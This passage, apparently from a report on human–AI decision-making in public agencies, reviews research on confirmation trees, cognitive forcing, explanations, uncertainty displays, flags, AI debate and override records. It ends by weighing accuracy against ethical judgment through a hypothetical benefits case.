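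Since Minab, US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using more AI makes sense if old records were the problem, because software can check the date of every image faster than any analyst. It would help less if an analyst had a warning but nobody to report it to. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* emphasises that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Commanders also need to accept the delay when analysts do so.

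Restricting overrides may make sense in some offices. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse choices than the algorithm, so a rule that made them think harder before overriding it might have helped. An agency could test this by randomly assigning some offices to require a supervisor's approval for overrides, and others to send the supervisor equal numbers of acceptances and overrides. Independent reviewers would then check a random sample of decisions from each office for both kinds of mistake.

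## Designing when and how people see AI advice

An officer who has enough time and no reason to fear overriding the AI may still follow a wrong recommendation because it was the first thing she saw. Designers can change when the advice appears, what form it takes and what she has to do before accepting it. Researchers have tested many of these design choices, but mostly on questions that have a right answer.

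### Deciding separately

The simplest change is to ask the officer for her own answer before showing her the system's, and then let her revise it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions in this order than when they saw the advice first. But when the two answers differ, she still has to judge which one is wrong, and people are often bad at that.

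In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system each decide a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person makes the final decision.

Suppose the question is a yes-or-no one, people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases:

- The first person and the AI are both right in 56 (0.7 × 0.8).
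- They are both wrong in six (0.3 × 0.2).
- They disagree in the other 38, and the second person gets 70% of those right, or 26.6.

The tree is therefore right in 82.6% of cases, while a majority vote among three people would be right in 78.4%. The tree also needs fewer people per case: 1.38, compared with 2.42 for a vote in which the third person takes part only if the first two disagree.

The tree overrides the AI only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. In the example, two people correct the AI in 9.8% of cases and wrongly overrule it in 7.2%, so the tree is right 2.6 percentage points more often than the AI alone. A better AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the tree would be right only 88.9% of the time. When each person is right 70% of the time, the tree beats the AI only if the AI's accuracy is below about 84.5%.

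Errors are rarely independent, because the person and the AI usually read the same file and miss the same facts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) model this in *The hybrid confirmation tree* by assuming that the AI and the second person sometimes repeat the first person's answer. They measure the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. With a kappa of 0.3 between the first person and each of the others, their formulas give an accuracy of about 77%, which is worse than the AI alone. The first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer in about 12 cases out of 100, compared with six if their errors were independent, and nobody looks at those cases again.

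Berger and colleagues also tried the tree on six sets of real decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses, forecasts of world events and predictions of rearrest. It beat a three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the AI alone did better than the tree every time. On these tasks, an organisation would therefore have had reason to use the tree only if it wanted a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as the law or public trust.

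### The tree compared with ordinary advice

Most offices show the recommendation to one person, who accepts or rejects it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong. In those cases, people who had already given their own answer adopted the AI's advice only 34% of the time, while a second person in the tree, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI 71% of the time.

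When the AI was wrong, however, the tree did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. People who had correctly disagreed with the AI kept their answer 80% of the time, while the second person in the tree rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. An office that mainly wants protection against the AI's mistakes might reasonably prefer ordinary advice.

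Explanations did not close the gap. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, about equal in two and worse in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on that task, so the second person did little better than chance.

The tree needed a second person in between 22% and 49% of cases, so part of its advantage may come from the extra labour. The researchers also put it together from decisions that people had already made separately, so nobody knew they were settling a dispute. A real second officer would know, and might read the file more carefully. The choice of second officer also matters, because people paired with a weak tie-breaker did worse than they would have with ordinary advice.

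### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with AI advice. One hid the advice until the user clicked a button, one asked for the user's own answer first, and one made the user wait 30 seconds.

Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, some used a forcing design, and some had no AI. The share who found the right ingredient was:

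| Questions | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the success rate on questions the AI got wrong, though people without AI still did far better on those questions. Total accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people a few points less accurate when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise says that forcing in this experiment reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad. Forcing may still be worthwhile if following a bad recommendation does more harm than rejecting a good one.

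Participants found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, the designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped other people. For just finding the ingredient, both groups benefited by similar amounts.

In a later, less encouraging test, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about violence risk (n = 373), particularly among people who do not enjoy mental effort (*AI Watchdog*, 2026). Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 60 cases would use half an hour of an officer's day, enough for four more cases at seven minutes each.

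### Explanations and feedback

AI advice generally improves people's decisions, but the result is usually worse than the AI could achieve alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the early evidence using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, people with AI did better than people alone across 106 experiments (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Combining them brought a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better.

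In an experiment by Goh and colleagues, physicians with the AI model GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. MIT Sloan reports Thomas Malone's explanation that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The newest update covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 measured effects. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), with the average person using AI outperforming about 70% of people without it. The combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effects allowed that comparison. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages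 are a poor guide to any particular office. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

In this update, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone, but the researchers report no such link with improvements over the better of the person or the AI alone. An earlier reanalysis of the studies in the 2024 review, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), suggests a possible reason. Only 10 of the 74 studies ever told participants the right answers. When participants got explanations without this feedback, human–AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the combinations seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though the credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random,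 so other differences between them could be responsible. But it makes sense that people need to see when an explanation led to a wrong answer before they can learn which explanations to distrust.

Checking an explanation must also be easier than making the decision. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. An officer can check "Two letters came back" against the file in seconds. But to check "A hospital stay that ended before the deadline is not good cause", she has to make the judgment herself, and she will never learn the right answer from feedback.

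### Displayed uncertainty

Showing an officer how sure the system is about each case could help her decide which files to read. Suppose she has 60 cases but can read only 20 files. The system is right 98% of the time in the 40 cases it marks as clear, and 70% of the time in the 20 it marks as doubtful. It will make about seven mistakes, six of them in the doubtful cases. She would see those six if she read the doubtful files, but only about two mistakes if she picked 20 files at random.

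The experimental support for such displays is weak. In the meals experiment, telling participants when the AI was unsure made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. In the 2024 review, showing the AI's confidence did not make people and AI together perform better than the better of the two alone. The benefits example also works only if the percentages are accurate. Even then, the system might mark a case as clear because nobody entered the phone call that would have cast doubt on it.

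### Flags instead of instructions

Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when the law added a recommendation to a risk level they already knew. An experiment on emergency calls suggests that removing the recommendation can reduce a system's influence. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes how AI models, some of them biased, gave some participants instructions, such as to call the police or seek medical help, and showed others only a flag when the system rated violence as likely. The biased instructions strongly influenced people, but those who saw biased flags kept their original, unbiased judgment.

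A flag that people can easily disregard may also help less when the system is right. Some professionals find predictions hard to use, too. One emergency clinician interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) said of a "medium risk" label, "I'll be like, is it recommended, or is it not?" If staff decide for themselves when a label calls for action, each may choose a different threshold. An office can avoid this by setting a threshold and stating how it weighs acting needlessly against failing to act when needed. An officer who departs from the threshold then knows which value judgment she is questioning.

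### Arguments for both sides

The agent in the farming experiment argued mostly for one measure of productivity. A different design would give the arguments for each measure. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that systems offer evidence for and against the main options and make no recommendation. It objects that even cognitive forcing designs explain only the machine's choice.

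Tests of this proposal have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw evidence about each option were more accurate and followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who got a recommendation, though they also rejected slightly more good ones. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) gave participants 20 facts about each of four people and asked them to estimate whether each person earned more than the median income. Participants could click to see evidence for and against, but they engaged with it only superficially, and their estimates were not significantly better. Kornowicz notes that the earlier experiment showed some evidence by default, so hiding it behind buttons may have made people less likely to use it.

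Experienced doctors may benefit more from AI that shows them evidence for opposing diagnoses. In *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2025), 16 spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with images highlighting that evidence. The experienced doctors became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), but the less experienced ones gained less. All of them looked at each X-ray twice, which could have helped even without the AI.

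In the largest of these tests, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. Two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers, with three short turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and people could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate better than a single adviser, for claims about COVID-19. People who began with mainstream scientific views were especially vulnerable to an adviser that disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

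These comparisons put the single adviser at a disadvantage, because Carro and colleagues made it argue for the wrong answer in half of the sessions. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, someone who always accepts its advice will also be right 90% of the time, far more often than the people who watched the debates. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is.

Presenting both sides may also suit judgment calls, where the aim is to show the person that she has a choice. An analyst who read both arguments would at least know that the board might care about costs as well as land. But these experiments scored answers as right or wrong, so they did not test this. Presenting both sides can also mislead people if one side is much weaker. An officer who reads equally polished arguments for and against excusing a claimant who was on holiday might wrongly conclude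 that the case is close.

### Recording reasons

Asking for a reason when someone overrides the system makes the decision easier to review, but none of these studies tested whether it improves decisions. The nearest evidence comes from *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, in which emergency clinicians worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation that stayed in the patient's record. Such a record could therefore discourage justified overrides. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) adds that audit logs improve accountability with some loss of privacy, which would matter if an officer had to write down details of a claimant's illness.

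Recording the officer's first answer, before she sees the advice, may be more useful. The office could then count how often the advice changed her mind and, when the correct answer is later known, check whether the change was an improvement. The officer would have to trust that her manager would not punish her for wrong first answers, or she would soon learn to enter whatever she expected the system to recommend.

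### Does accuracy protect ethical judgment?

Berger and colleagues write that the confirmation tree "inherently guarantees human agency and accountability", because at least one person has approved every decision. But the guarantee is limited. Marsh, for example, was in hospital for most of the time he had to return his form. If the first officer decided to stop his payment because the form was late, and the AI recommended the same, the case would end there. Phoning Marsh would not be one of the two options, and no second officer would see the file.

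A vote can also leave the office without a defensible reason for its decision. Suppose the AI votes to continue the payment. The first officer believes that Marsh was in hospital but votes to stop it because he then had four days at home. The second thinks four days would have been too short for someone so ill, but votes to stop it because she doubts he was in hospital. The payment stops by two votes to one, although two of the three voters reject each ground for stopping it. Nobody has weighed the facts and the competing values together to reach a judgment that the office could explain to Marsh.

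The office could let the second officer read both sets of reasons, phone Marsh and choose a different response. She could then take responsibility for the whole decision. But she would lose the independence that makes the tree accurate, because the AI's argument might persuade her. She could vote first and read the reasons afterwards, but each case would take longer. None of this helps when the first officer and the AI agree, so the office would also need to give some of those cases a full second reading.

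When two officers disagree on a judgment call, the second is not correcting an error. If officers repeatedly disagree over the same kind of case, the office has good reason to discuss its policy, and settling each disagreement by a vote could hide that need.

An office does make one value judgment when it sets up the tree, because someone has to choose how sure the AI must be before its output counts as a vote to stop a payment. The office can base that threshold on the usual harms of the two mistakes, but no threshold accounts for whatever makes Marsh's case unusual.

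Some researchers have begun to measure more than accuracy. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza's *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* describes an ongoing study that compares a single recommendation with arguments for two diagnoses. Its 22-item questionnaire measures how strongly clinicians felt that the system steered them, that the decision was their own and that they were responsible for it. These feelings matter, but the farming experiment suggests that they are weak evidence of independent judgment.

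The invented files proposed for measuring deskilling could also test these designs, if officers decided the same files under each design. Asking officers, before they see any advice, what they still need to know seems especially worth testing, because giving a yes-or-no answer first can commit them too early. The test should let officers ask for more information and credit them for doing so, since neither "stop" nor "continue" was a good answer to Marsh's file until someone had spoken to him.
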